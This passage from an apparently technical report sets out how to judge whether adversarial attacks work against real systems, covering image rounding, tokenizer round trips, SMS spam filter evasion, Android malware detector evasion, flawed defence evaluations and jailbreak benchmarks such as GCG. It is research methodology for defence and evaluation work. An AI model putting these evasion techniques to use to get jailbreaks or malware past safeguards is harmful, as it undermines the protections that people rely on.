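Changing one setting at a time also helps. *ML-EXray* (2021), a study of models that run on phones and other small devices, starts with the preprocessing used in training and then introduces a single mistake, such as the wrong colour order or orientation.

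Carlini and colleagues suggest a further check for defences that make several changes to a system. The researcher removes the parts meant to provide security, leaves the rest in place and repeats the attack. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is probably obstructing it.

Retraining a model can change its results by chance, so testing one trained model of each kind may not be enough. In the fetal ultrasound study, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, the standard deviation of the average error across five trained models was 12.03 mm when the software squeezed the images to fit and 0.57 mm when it letterboxed them. A comparison based on one model could therefore have made the effect of resizing look much larger or smaller than it was.

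### Does the attack survive being saved?

Attack algorithms often treat brightness as a continuous quantity, but an ordinary 8-bit image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) converts each altered pixel with

saved value = round(255 × (x + δ)),

where *x* is the original brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and δ is the change. If an attack raises every pixel by 0.4 of a brightness level, rounding removes the whole change and the saved file is identical to the original.

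*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) explains that converting a model's input into a valid image and back doesn't return exactly the same numbers. According to *Walking on the Edge* (2019), this hardly matters for large changes, but an attack that makes a very small change may produce an image only just across the decision boundary. Rounding can then move it back to the correct class.

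When rounding breaks an attack, the attacker can sometimes repair it. The attack in the 2016 paper changes one pixel at a time until it works again, and the paper counts only attacks that succeed as valid images. Any paper that claims an attack on a real system can apply the same standard by saving the image in a format the service accepts, loading it through the full pipeline and classifying it again.

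For text, the equivalent question is whether an attacker could produce the token ids by typing. A simple test decodes the ids into text and encodes the text again:

encode(decode(x)) = x.

Splitting "penguin" into "peng" and "uin" fails this test, because the Llama 3 tokenizer turns the word back into "p" and "enguin".

GCG, a widely used attack, searches for harmful prompts by replacing one token at a time. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that discards candidates that fail the round-trip test but keeps them if they all fail. The final prompt can therefore fail the test, so a researcher has to check it as well.

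Testing only the attacker's part of the prompt can also miss token sequences that text can't produce, because a tokenizer might combine "under" at the end of one part with "stand" at the start of the next into a single token. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, therefore encodes the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 runs of GCG, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing filters did. The problem affected 94% of the runs, and up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the existing filters were impossible to produce from text.

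An attack that fails these tests may still work for someone who can submit token ids directly, as in the experiments by Geh and colleagues. The paper then needs to state that the attacker has this access.

### Does it survive delivery?

An input that is saved correctly can still change on its way to the target. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested this by sending altered messages from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Each phone received 10 messages of each type over each service. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact, but the direction controls that reorder text did not, because the messaging app corrupted them during composition.

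Reordering had produced the lowest detection rates for all three spam-filtering apps:

| App | Original spam | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Reordered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 31.7% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% | 36.7% |

The delivery check showed that the researchers couldn't send the reordering attack, which had produced the paper's most alarming result. They still report the figures but exclude reordering from their threat model.

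This was a small test from one phone. The paper notes that most commercial spam comes from software rather than a person's phone, and a spammer using such software would avoid the messaging app that corrupted the characters. The results therefore don't rule out reordering by other routes.

### Attacks that have to work as real objects

Changing a program is harder than changing a picture because an attacker needs the program to keep working. A malware detector may represent an Android app as a list of ones and zeros showing which permissions, web addresses and other components it contains. A researcher can easily change a zero to a one in an experiment, but a real attacker has to add that component to the app and make sure the app still runs and does its intended harm.

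Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, ask researchers to specify four things:

- which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it
- what the altered object must still do, and which tests check this
- how it will look plausible to someone who inspects it
- which preprocessing it must survive.

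An earlier attack they review added entries to the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components. The app still worked, but software that looks for unused permissions could remove the additions.

Changes to a real app also have side effects. To add one component, an attacker may have to add other code that component depends on. If *x* is the app's original list of numbers, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η. The side effects can make the attack stronger or weaker, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

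Pierazzi and colleagues dealt with this by copying working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. In experiments with about 170,000 apps, they evaded a leading malware detector and a hardened version of it. Each altered app took a few minutes to produce on average.

They define an altered object *z′* as robust to a preprocessing step *A* if the step leaves it unchanged:

A(z′) = z′.

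This is stricter than many attacks need. JPEG compression may alter an adversarial image slightly without correcting the classifier's answer, and an image-scaling attack depends on the resizer changing the picture. A more useful test for a claim about *f∘t* is whether the system still gives the wrong answer after the expected preprocessing.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack with a real object is possible only if a suitable change to the model's input numbers exists. Such a change can exist even when the attack is impossible, because the attacker may have no way to build an object with those numbers. A successful attack on the model alone therefore doesn't show that the system is at risk.

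A failed attack on the model alone is reassuring only if the test covered every change in the model's input that an allowed change to the object could cause. For example, testing the model only with faint perturbations would miss an image-scaling attack.

### How evaluation code can mislead

A mistake in the evaluation pipeline can make a model look more robust than it is. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies six ways that gradient-based attacks fail and provides an automatic check for each. One check looks for inputs that fool a substitute, such as the model without its preprocessor, but not the full system. Such inputs suggest that the attack ignored part of the target.

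One defence compressed images as JPEGs. The original attack targeted the classifier without compression and left the defended system with 74% accuracy. Two other attacks that also ignored the compression left it with 51% and 70%. An attack that accounted for both the compression and a layer that interfered with the gradients reduced accuracy to 1%.

Pintor and colleagues also found that a common attack in four popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) mistakenly returned its last attempt even if an earlier one had fooled the model. The original evaluation of one defence they re-examined had discarded successful attacks in this way for 23% of the images.

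Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, a preprocessing defence that supposedly made classifiers far more robust. The evaluation used a gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues devised for preprocessors without a usable gradient. Sabre had a usable gradient, so the approximation hid information the attack needed. Removing the approximation took one line of code, and a longer attack then reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

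Sabre's developers responded by adding a rounding step with a faulty gradient that pointed away from adversarial examples. This time Carlini had to add the approximation to make the attack work. An evaluator therefore can't rely on one standard way of handling preprocessors.

The Sabre paper also made an existing defence look too weak, which inflated Sabre's apparent advantage. It reported that attacks on an adversarially trained model succeeded more than 70% of the time on handwritten digits, but a correct implementation would have given about 11%.

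A pipeline error can make a language model look fragile in the same way. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) originally reported that the unusual-segmentation attack by Geh and colleagues succeeded on 56.5% of 200 harmful requests, but the evaluation had used a defective chat template. After correcting the template and rerunning the attacks, the researchers found that the model was still vulnerable, but the success rate was 40.0%, more than a quarter lower than first reported.

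The software that judges the answers can also cause errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when a program judged the answers by keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged them with more detailed instructions. Keyword matching usually looks for standard refusal phrases, so it can count nonsense or a refusal in another language as a successful attack.

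### Checks that catch these errors

Some results are impossible or very unlikely if the evaluation is correct. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack doesn't succeed less often when it is allowed to make larger changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy at that limit. In another test, Sabre's accuracy on speech commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% with one.

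Researchers can also test a new attack on a system known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there, its failure on a new defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Low accuracy on unmodified inputs may reveal a faulty preprocessor, but a small mistake in a chat template may not affect ordinary answers enough for anyone to notice.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues mainly covers white-box tests of defences against adversarial examples. It excludes attackers who cause errors in the data pipeline, so a researcher can follow its checklist and still miss a pipeline weakness. Carlini and colleagues also warn against following the checklist mechanically, since an ineffective defence could pass every item.

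More recent guidance for language models also covers how researchers collect and judge answers. Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining success explicitly, allowing each attack the same number of responses and validating the judge. In their experiments, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. They also recommend reporting how often a model fails over repeated attempts, because it may refuse a request once and comply later.

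### Wording the claim

A title needn't list every version number, but it should name the right component. The table gives invented wordings for results discussed in this report:

| Too broad | More accurate |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers mistake sheep for wolves | Resizing can turn a picture of a sheep into a wolf before classification |
| Chatbots misread financial charts | Discarding transparency can give a chatbot a different chart from the one people see |
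| Language models obey forged role markers | Reserved token ids make forged role markers more effective on several open-weight models |
| JPEG compression protects image classifiers | JPEG compression weakens attacks that ignore it |
| Half of the attack's success comes from the resizer | Hardening the resizer halves the attack's success against the ordinary model |

The abstract can then give the systems, the attacker's access and the success rates. If the researchers tested a commercial service from outside, as in Liu and Ming's PDF tests, they should present the cause of its failure as an inference, however likely it is.

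Researchers can also blame the pipeline too readily. If they call a problem a resizing bug because smoothing stops the attack, they suggest that a new resizer would be enough, even if the classifier is still vulnerable.

### Does the cause matter to a real attacker?

One could object that these distinctions matter only to researchers. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter doesn't care which component fails. For an operator estimating the risk, the success rate against the whole system is indeed the most important number. The SMS results are useful to phone users even though nobody outside the companies knows why the apps missed the messages.

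But the operator also has to decide what to repair. In the two-by-two example, the operator can't tell from the original 80% success rate that hardening the preprocessor would help more than retraining the model. Retraining first would take more effort and bring a smaller improvement.

The cause also affects where else the attack is likely to work. A weakness in a resizer threatens other models that use it with the same settings, and may disappear when a product switches to another library. A model weakness can remain after that switch and affect every product built on the same weights. If a paper reports only a success rate for one complete system, operators of other systems can't tell whether to expect the same problem.
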